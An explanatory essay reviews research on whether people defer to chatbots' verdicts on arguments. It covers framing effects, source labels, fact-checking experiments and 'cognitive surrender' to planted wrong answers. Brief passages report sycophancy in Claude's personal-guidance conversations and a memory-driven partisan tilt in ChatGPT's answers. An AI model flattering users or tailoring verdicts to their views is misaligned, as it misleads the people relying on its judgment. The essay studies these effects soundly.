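# Deferring to language models about which arguments deserve attention

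## What does it mean to let a language model decide which arguments deserve attention?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People now ask them to assess arguments as well as to provide facts and drafts. They ask whether an essay is well reasoned, whether a theory deserves to be taken seriously, or which side of a dispute has the better case. The answer often determines whether they read the essay or write a reply.

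Suppose a reader wants to form a view on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and has found twenty long posts on the question. The reader pastes each post into a chatbot, asks whether the argument is strong, and reads only the four that get a yes. The reader's picture of the debate now depends on those four posts and on the chatbot's verdicts about the other sixteen. Here and below, a verdict is an overall judgment, by a model or a person, that an argument is good, bad or worth attention.

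A reader who does this isn't necessarily lazy, because nobody has time to check everything. If each of the twenty posts runs to 4,000 words and the reader manages 240 words a minute, reading them all takes about five and a half hours. Checking them takes longer. A sentence like "congestion charges have hurt shops wherever cities tried them" takes ten seconds to write and perhaps an afternoon to check, because somebody has to find the cities, find the figures and work out what else changed in the same years. Chatbots have widened this gap, since they can produce a fluent case for either side in under a minute. Every reader therefore filters somehow, if only by starting at the top of the page and stopping when tired.

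Before chatbots, people mostly filtered by reputation. They read authors who had been right before, or who worked at a university they had heard of. This takes almost no effort, but it ignores the text, so good arguments by unknown authors tend to go unread. Editors do read the text, but they reject most of it, partly based on what sells. A friend may be the best filter, since a friend knows what the reader already knows, but few people have a friend who has read all twenty posts.

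A chatbot seems to combine several advantages. It processes the whole text in seconds, whether the writer is a stranger or a professor. But it shares a weakness with the older filters. Readers discover a bad post that a filter lets through when they read it, but they never learn about a good post that it throws away. They can therefore use a poor filter for years and remain satisfied with it.

### True, good, or worth the time

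People ask chatbots three different questions in nearly the same words. "Is this claim true?" is about the world. "Is this argument good?" is about whether the reasons given support the conclusion. "Is this worth my time?" is partly about what the reader already knows and what they have to decide.

Whether an argument is correct doesn't settle whether it deserves attention. Zeno of Elea argued that a runner can never finish a race, because the runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. The conclusion is false, since runners do finish races, but the argument still deserves attention because philosophers and mathematicians learned a great deal by working out exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. Conversely, a proof that 91 is not a prime number (it is 7 times 13) is correct, but most people have no reason to read one.

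A chatbot that sorts posts by how likely they are to be correct can recommend the wrong one. For example, a reader might plan to give £1,000 to a charity. One post defends that choice and is 95% likely to be right. Another argues that a different charity does twice as much good per pound, and is 10% likely to be right. Reading the first post won't change the reader's decision, so it is worth roughly nothing to them. If the second post is right, switching does as much extra good as giving another £1,000 to the original charity. Assuming a careful reading is enough to tell whether the second post is right, the expected gain from reading it is a tenth of that, or £100, for about a quarter of an hour's work.

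Usage data from X (formerly Twitter) suggest that people ask separately whether something is true and which side is right. Users there can tag Grok, a chatbot developed by X's sister company xAI, in any public thread and get a public reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 and sorted the requests by purpose. Verification requests, such as "Is this true?", made up 17.8%. Another 12.5% were classed as debate, which included "Who is right?" and "What do you think about this?" as well as whether Messi is a better footballer than Ronaldo. None of the nine categories is for "should I bother reading this?", so the study doesn't show how often people make the request that matters most to the reader with twenty posts.

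### Deference and weighing the reasons

A mechanic tells a driver that the brake pads need replacing. The driver has never seen a brake pad and pays for new ones. The driver is deferring, which means changing one's view because a source said so rather than because one found its reasons good. Now suppose the mechanic holds the old pad next to a new one and shows that the lining has worn down to the metal. The driver can see the difference and understands what metal on metal will do. This driver is weighing the reasons, which means changing one's view because one has judged the reasons, whoever offered them. A rough test is whether a stranger with the same two pads would have convinced the driver just as well. If so, the driver was weighing the reasons.

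Deference can be reasonable, since nobody has time to become a competent judge of everything. Drivers, for example, rely on competent mechanics to keep their brakes working. But deference is reasonable only if the source is reliable on the matter in question and the person deferring has some grounds for thinking so.

Chatbots usually give reasons for their verdicts, which makes it harder to tell whether a reader is weighing those reasons or deferring. If a chatbot says, "This post is weak: its main claim rests on one city, and it ignores the effect on bus times," someone who hasn't read the post can judge whether those flaws would make it weak, but must take the chatbot's word that the post has them. The reader is therefore still partly deferring. Experimenters who study moral advice from chatbots have approached the same problem by comparing advice given with and without reasons.

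Grok often gives little evidence when it fact-checks posts on X. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined its replies to people who had asked whether a post was true. They found that 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. A reader given only a verdict can accept it, reject it or look elsewhere, but has no evidence to assess.

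### What goes into a model's verdict

Researchers call a large language model (LLM) an LLM judge when someone has asked it to rate, rank or choose between texts. The reader with the twenty posts has set one up without calling it that. AI companies do it on purpose and at scale. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic, to improve its Claude models' relationship advice, had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles.

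A language model produces its answer a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. The prompt contains the pasted post and the reader's question, along with the earlier conversation, the company's instructions, and often notes the chatbot saved from previous chats. Nothing in this process guarantees that the model assesses the argument before it takes the rest of the prompt into account. The process also involves chance, so the same prompt can produce a somewhat different answer on a second try.

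Framing is anything in a prompt, other than the argument itself, that can change the model's verdict on that argument, most obviously the wording of the question. In *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026), six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already in place, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was presented as a new proposal. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind, so the effect does not occur in every subject. Still, a reader who asks "should the city keep its congestion charge?" may get a different answer from one who asks "should the city introduce a congestion charge?", even though both believe they asked about the same arguments.

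Some framing is invisible to the person asking. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026) had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same political questions through their own accounts in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. They asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The judges were not told which answers drew on memory. This is a form of blind evaluation, which means judging a text without being told who wrote it or who is asking.

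With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift is small, the analysis is preliminary, and the questions concerned candidates and policies rather than the quality of arguments. But the users had not told ChatGPT their party for the purpose of the study, and the tilt was mostly in what the answers emphasised, which a reader would have trouble noticing. Even with memory off, models can often still access a user's full name and rough location, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy.

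A source label is a statement, true or false, of who wrote a text or gave a verdict. If a reader copies a post with its byline, the model gets a source label along with the argument. Labels also affect people, who might hear the same verdict as "ChatGPT thinks this is weak" or "my brother thinks this is weak". Deleting a byline is easy, but the author's name may still appear in the text, or a well-known piece may be recognisable without it.

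Another problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the person asking. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Using an automatic classifier, the company found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance in March and April 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships. Those rates are for personal advice from models that Anthropic has since replaced, so they can't be used to estimate how often models are sycophantic when judging essays. But the same thing could happen when a reader asks a model about a post that attacks the reader's own view, because the person asking is again a party to the dispute.

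A model can assess an argument's validity to some extent without any information about who is asking. To judge whether the argument is worth a particular person's time, it needs information about what that person has read, believes and has to decide. The same information also lets the model tailor its answer to what the person would like to hear.

### How common is the habit?

About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). The same survey of 5,119 adults, as reported by the Social Science Research Council, found that about four in ten use them to search for information and 13% use them for news. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI classed 49% of ChatGPT messages as "asking", as opposed to getting a task done or expressing oneself. Most of these messages have nothing to do with disputes.

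The public record on X comes closer. Wack and Warren drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies nearly half a million in two months, or about 8,000 a day. They cite an earlier count by Renault and colleagues, which found 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and the rival service Perplexity between February and September 2025. But when Wack and Warren had a language model sort their sample by sincerity, it marked 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, and spot-checks found users who tagged Grok just to mock the person who had posted.

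Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies within existing threads, and that 76.8% of users called on it only once in the sample. A great many people have tried asking Grok, but the data give little sign that many of them do so routinely, at least in public.

For private conversations, the best evidence comes from large collections of chat logs. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. Even in those, people mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows a panel of Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT histories, found that 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law. Of those, 43% concern society at large and the rest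 mostly concern the user's own taxes, benefits or legal troubles. So about one conversation in thirty in this panel is about public questions of any kind, and requests to assess an argument can only be a fraction of that. Neither study's count would include arguments about science, philosophy or a colleague's paper.

Surveys about news come closest to measuring filtering itself. Amy Ross Arguedas reports in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, and that around a third of those users ask it to evaluate news sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* puts that share at 33% across 45 markets and adds that this use ranks especially high where press freedom or trust in news is low. So about three in a hundred respondents ask a chatbot which sources to believe, which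 is closer to the old practice of filtering by reputation than to assessing a particular argument.

The evidence on quarrels between people who know each other is poor. TechRadar's *Should you use ChatGPT to win an argument?* describes people who feed text messages and even voice notes into ChatGPT to analyse the other person's intent and prepare a reply. Sandle (2026), in *AI wants the last word*, observes that a growing number of people now involve a chatbot between having a reaction and expressing it. Neither gives a count. CMOtech US reports a survey by the company Use Postal in which 9% had used AI to avoid an argument with their partner and another 22% would consider it, but the survey is commercial, and avoiding an argument is different from asking who is right. As a rough cross-check, people sought personal guidance in about 6% of the conversations with Claude in Anthropic's sample,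 and 12% of those concerned relationships, which is about seven conversations in a thousand.

None of these figures includes a count of people who ask a chatbot whether an argument is worth reading. Such requests are probably a small share of chatbot use, but with more than a billion people using AI, they can still determine how many readers a very large number of arguments get.

Whether the reader with the twenty posts is acting sensibly depends on whether people trust a model's verdict more than a person's, and whether they check it before acting on it. It also depends on how often such verdicts are right and how much they change with the author's name or the asker's stake in the answer. If many readers rely on the same few models, it also matters what happens to ideas the models rate poorly, and whether someone could use readers' trust in the models to persuade them. We need to answer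 these questions before we can say when a single reader may reasonably rely on a verdict, and how to ask for one.

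## Do people trust a model's verdict on an argument more than a person's?

Suppose ChatGPT tells the reader with the twenty posts that the seventh is badly argued. Would the reader be more or less likely to drop the post if a colleague who follows transport policy had said so in the same words?

Psychologists studied a general version of this question well before chatbots and reached opposite answers. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) recounts that an influential 2015 paper found people less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a person's, while a widely noted 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from AI. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgment. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports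 that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

Two large reviews have since pooled the experiments. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task requires no attention to individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average rating of the AI would be higher than roughly 61% of the ratings of the human. Everywhere else, they favoured the human by 0.50 standard deviations. For example, people are content for AI to detect fraud, but they want a human doctor or recruiter. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found an average aversion to it of 0.21 standard deviations,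 which had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

Verdicts on arguments fall on both sides of this divide. The theory predicts that people who think a model reasons well will prefer its verdict on whether an argument is valid, but will prefer the verdict of a person who knows them on whether a post is worth their time. To see what people actually do, we have to look at experiments that change only who a text or verdict is attributed to.

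### Who wrote it, and who judged it

A source label can name an argument's author, which leaves readers to judge the argument themselves, or it can name a judge, whose verdict readers can accept or reject.

Most experiments label a text as written by a person or a machine and test whether the label changes how kindly people read it. This is only indirect evidence of whether people trust a model's verdicts. A verdict is also a piece of writing, so someone who distrusts AI prose may distrust an AI's verdict too. But people can also accept judgments from a tool whose writing they wouldn't want to read, as many do with a spellchecker's corrections.

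How much people say they trust a source can also differ from how much it influences them. A person may call ChatGPT unreliable on a questionnaire and then change an answer because ChatGPT disagreed with it. Similarly, a reader who dismisses a post because a chatbot judged it unfavorably has acted on that verdict, whatever they say about chatbots in general.

### When the label names the author

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, a deceptive error of reasoning. One of these argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw all 32 comments under a single label or no label. In reality, people had written every comment with help from AI.

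| Label on the comments | Logic of the fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

In the bottom row, fallacies with an AI label scored slightly higher than the same fallacies with no label, which suggests that people don't mark AI down. The gap between the human and AI labels came from the human label, which raised the score of fallacies by almost a full point. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Participants who saw either of the two human-led labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they were relying on the label and reading less closely. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated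 the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings of logic didn't differ significantly between any two labels.

Participants who saw no label were nearly a point stricter than those who saw the human label, which is puzzling because most people presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment under a news story. Perhaps the group without labels suspected AI, or perhaps being told that a human wrote something makes people more lenient than merely assuming it does. The participants had also just read an introduction to fallacies and then met one in every second comment, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through a thread.

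The participants in this experiment were the judges, so none of them received a verdict. But if a human name affects readers of a verdict the way it affects readers of a comment, they would check a colleague's "this is badly argued" less carefully than ChatGPT's.

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found a preference for AI across four experiments with about 2,100 people. Participants read an argument against their own position, and only the named source varied. When the topic was universal healthcare, participants thought the text was less biased and more informative, and its source less intent on persuading them, if it was attributed to ChatGPT rather than to another participant.

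A random participant is a weak comparison for ChatGPT on healthcare policy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the human version attributed to an expert on the topic. Participants still rated ChatGPT more informative (6.35 against 5.82) and less biased (4.21 against 5.06). The widest gap was in how much they thought the source wanted to persuade them (5.26 against 6.54). Expertise apparently didn't help much when the expert argued against the participants' own view. The expert even seemed more biased than the random participant had in the earlier experiment (5.06 against 4.64), though these ratings come from different groups of people.

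The other two experiments measured more than impressions of the source. People who disagreed with an argument about vaccination were more open to it, and more willing to share it and look for further information, when the label named the chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer. On gun control, people were more receptive to an argument attributed to Google's PaLM 2 model than to one attributed to an advocacy group, and afterwards felt slightly warmer towards the opposing side. Some of this advantage may be dislike of influencers and advocacy groups, who persuade people for a living. Participants also only said they would be willing to look for information, and nobody tracked what they went on to read. Still, of all the experiments with author labels, these provide the most evidence about attention. They suggest that a reader who favours a congestion charge would be more willing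 to read the case against it if it were attributed to a chatbot. They don't show that the reader would be better informed afterwards. Tormala told Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate".

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, come closer to testing verdicts, because each text they used answered yes or no to a question about what someone should do and then justified the answer. One dilemma was whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. People wrote some of the answers, and two older models from the GPT-3.5 family wrote the rest. For each answer, 153 new participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the judgment and with the justification.

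Participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. On everyday questions with no moral stakes, they agreed more with the human answers. On dilemmas like the footbridge, they agreed more with the models' answers, mainly those of the newer model. But in every category, with both models pooled, they agreed less with answers they believed were AI-made, so they could prefer a model's judgment as long as they thought it came from a person.

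Participants guessed for themselves whether a person or an AI had written each answer, so the experiment can't show whether their beliefs affected their agreement. Someone who found an answer sensible may have concluded for that reason that a person wrote it. For the newer model's answers to footbridge-type dilemmas, the gap between "believed human" and "believed AI" was also too small to be statistically significant.

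In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that some came from GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning above the human reasoning on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of the texts, they correctly identified them more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's reasoning seemed too good. So any aversion to AI moral judgment need not come from the quality of the model's output.

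### Why these results can all be true

The human source differs across these experiments. In Nahar and colleagues' study it was an unknown commenter on fairly neutral news, and people seem to have given the commenter the benefit of the doubt. In the Stanford experiments it was someone arguing against the participant. People avoid sources from outside their own group even when group membership is irrelevant to the task, according to *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*. Attributing the same opposing argument to ChatGPT means that it no longer appears to come from an opponent.

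The AI label may have little effect, and the human label may account for most of the difference, helping a text when the human seems harmless and hurting it when the human seems hostile. The comment ratings fit this explanation well, since comments labeled as AI-written were rated close to those with no label. For the Stanford experiments it remains a guess, because Lu and colleagues report no group that read the arguments without a source.

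The experimenters also measured different things, and a person can be willing to hear an argument while being strict about its logic. Someone might open an AI-written case against the congestion charge because it doesn't feel like an attack, then notice its fallacies more readily because no named person vouches for it. That person would appear to favour AI in one study and humans in the other.

Openness doesn't reliably lead people to change their minds, either. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that when 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gives a reason to expect the opposite: people don't worry about losing face in front of a machine, so they should resist its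 corrections less. The review also describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. But Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues whose title states that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects. The AI label thus seems either to make messages less persuasive or to make no difference. The best evidence that it makes them more persuasive comes from Lu and colleagues, who call it preliminary.

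### When the label names the judge

Fact-checking is the most familiar case in which a model gives a verdict and someone else decides what to do with it. The verdict is about whether a claim is true rather than whether an argument is good, but the model has the same role as it would in judging an argument.

An early experiment seemed to show that people make better use of a person's verdicts than of a model's. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw human fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some saw none. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a participant believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while compulsory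 ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

ChatGPT 3.5 identified only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, called 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. The better quality of the human fact-checks could therefore explain the whole difference, without any preference for human judges. Also, participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks knew where they came from, but the researchers didn't tell the other group that people had written theirs.

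The model's verdicts influenced participants. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline was about 13 points lower than among people who saw no fact-check.

Newer models are much better at this, and people follow them a good deal. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. They gave each chatbot a political slant by restricting it to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and instructing it to reflect the matching ideology. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. The chatbots judged 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the slant and the kind of headline.

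When a chatbot correctly called a true headline true, people's trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in one experiment and 1.09 in the other. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much, 0.96 and 1.02 points. People were harder to mislead about false headlines. A wrong verdict raised trust in them by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other, while a correct verdict lowered it by about 0.8 points.

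Most participants noticed which way their chatbot leaned, but the lean had little effect. It mattered mainly for true headlines that were politically unwelcome, where a chatbot from the other side raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. People can apparently be swayed by a chatbot from the other side even though they prefer one from their own. Given the choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

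He and colleagues had no group with a human fact-checker, so they can't say whether a person's verdict would have changed people's ratings more. The chatbots also gave reasons and usually cited at least three sources, so some participants who changed their ratings may have been weighing those reasons, including bad reasons for a wrong verdict, rather than deferring to the chatbot.

### The teachers and the wrong mark

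One experiment kept the verdict the same but varied who was said to have given it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had. Then they asked the teachers what mark the work deserved.

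The 5 was always wrong, which was easy to see from a list next to the exercise showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2, so the mark was either three points too harsh or three points too lenient.

Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an algorithm had given it. The first group removed a little over half of the harsh mark's error, and the second a little under half. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, which is the source of their headline figure of 22%. For the lenient mark, they found no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a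 moderate effect in either direction.

This is a very clear case of deference, because the mark came without reasons and the teachers had everything they needed to work out the correct mark themselves. If the label changed their answer, it was because of who had supposedly given the mark.

The teachers corrected the algorithm less than they corrected the human colleague, but they rated its ability lower and, when asked about AI grading in general, were slightly unwilling to allow it. The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is therefore somewhat misleading, because the teachers didn't say that they trusted the algorithm more. Their responses also reverse the usual pattern. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people lean towards AI more in the attitudes they express than in their behaviour.

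Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent, and that perceived competence explains most of the effect on marking. The effect is better established than this explanation, which doesn't fit their own figures well. Teachers who saw the harsh mark still rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's, though the gap was smaller than for the lenient mark. They also gave these ratings after settling on their own marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications of those marks.

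For someone filtering posts, harsh mistakes are the worrying ones because the reader never discovers them. If readers behave like the teachers, they would be slightly more likely to let a wrong rejection stand when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a colleague, and unlike the teachers, they would have no list of correct answers beside the text. But marking a five-answer exercise is very different from judging an essay, the label mentioned a grading system and not a chatbot, and the difference was a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale.

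### Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment

The most direct test would show people a debate, give them the same verdict from either a model or a person, and compare how often they accept it. No such experiment has turned up. The closest ones have people or models judge debates themselves and measure how well they do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after hearing two AI debaters argue opposite sides, or after talking to a single AI adviser who argued for one side. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to the adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares people with models as judges of debates. Neither study measures whose verdict an audience would accept.

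People don't generally trust a model's verdict on an argument more than a person's. They seem more willing to listen to a model than to a person they suspect of taking sides, but more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to a harmless stranger than to a model. People often move towards a model's verdict even when it is wrong, but only the experiment with the teachers compares this directly with a human verdict. In that experiment, teachers deferred slightly more to the algorithm than to a person when the marks were harsh, with no detectable extra deference when they were lenient. The reader who hears that the seventh post is badly argued would probably say they trust the colleague more than ChatGPT, but nobody has measured whether they would be any slower to drop the post on ChatGPT's word.

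## Do people check a model's verdict or simply accept it?

A reader who is told that a post is badly argued can still open it and look for the flaw, whoever made the judgment. Experimenters seldom watch people check in this way, so they have to infer it. One method is to give people wrong answers and count how often they accept them. Another is to keep a recommendation the same and change the reasons given for it. People who weigh the reasons should follow the recommendation more readily when the reasons are good, while people who defer should follow it either way.

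### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to mark what the person should do, from −50 (selfish) to +50 (altruistic).

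In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy. OpenAI's GPT-4o model had written all of it. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the adviser's name made no detectable difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. As with the Greek teachers, people's opinions of the source poorly predicted how much it influenced them.

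The second study tested whether an adviser's past performance matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at +38 on a scale from −50 to +50. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, and they answered it again.

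The useless version's advice influenced people as much as the useful version's. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart with the useful version, and the gap was, if anything, slightly larger with the useless one. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a good record could have added at most five points to the gap. Participants seem to have judged AdviceAI by its latest answer. After one sensible piece of advice, their average rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about zero.

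In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but each of three groups read different text with it. One group read plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the advice about as long as the other versions. A third read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

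With no reasons, people moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons, they moved about 10 points towards it, but the increase was not statistically significant. With absurd reasons, they moved 6.9 points away from it. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal before collecting the data, and they advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's advice, but not blindly. They think people glance at the advice to see whether it "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing is obviously wrong. They cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation on a life-and-death dilemma didn't make it more persuasive.

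There are some reasons to doubt this account. The group that supposedly got no reasons did get one, because the restated dilemma mentioned the $300 offer, and the extra money is the main reason to break the promise. Some of these participants may have reconsidered the money and changed their minds, which would count as weighing reasons. The study also wasn't precise enough to show that good reasons add nothing. By another rough calculation from the published figures, their true advantage could be anywhere from zero to about seven points, and seven points would double the effect of the bare recommendation. Nobody in the third study answered twice without advice, so some of the changed answers may have been ordinary second thoughts.

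Two findings hold up despite these doubts. People do notice nonsense, and an adviser's earlier nonsense doesn't make them resist later advice that sounds sensible. Neither finding offers much reassurance to the reader with the twenty posts. If a chatbot calls the seventh post weak because its main claim relies on evidence from one city, that reason sounds sensible enough to pass a quick check for nonsense, even if the post discusses nine cities.

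### Experience helps only if someone marks the answers

People should learn which advisers to trust by seeing how their advice turns out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. With some participants it argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and with others it always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then measured whether it persuaded participants in the last conversation.

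When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and with the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Participants tended to rely on the chatbot heavily from the start and cut back only once they had evidence that it was wrong.

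This is a problem for anyone who uses a chatbot to filter arguments, because they get no such feedback on the posts it rejects. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed chatbots more than human advisers (83% against 65%), but the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

### Puzzles with planted mistakes

The most detailed evidence on how often people accept wrong answers comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. Shaw and Nave were looking for cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator.

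The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 on its own.

Participants worked through seven such puzzles. Most participants had a chatbot built on GPT-4o next to each question and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It sounded confident and added a short explanation in both cases.

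In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. The figures for people with a chatbot include the puzzles on which they never opened it, which were nearly half of the total.

When the chatbot was set to be wrong and participants opened it, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure is easy to misquote because it excludes puzzles on which participants didn't open the chatbot. They gave the chatbot's answer on about 42% of all the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the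 time.

Even the correct figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to reach unaided. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer counts as having followed it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If all of that fall came from puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations, which is still a lot for puzzles that most adults could check on paper.

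Shaw and Nave recorded the answers people typed, so their experiments also can't show how much thought people gave the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gave reasons for its answers, and some participants may have weighed those reasons badly. "Surrender" is Shaw and Nave's interpretation of what was happening in people's heads.

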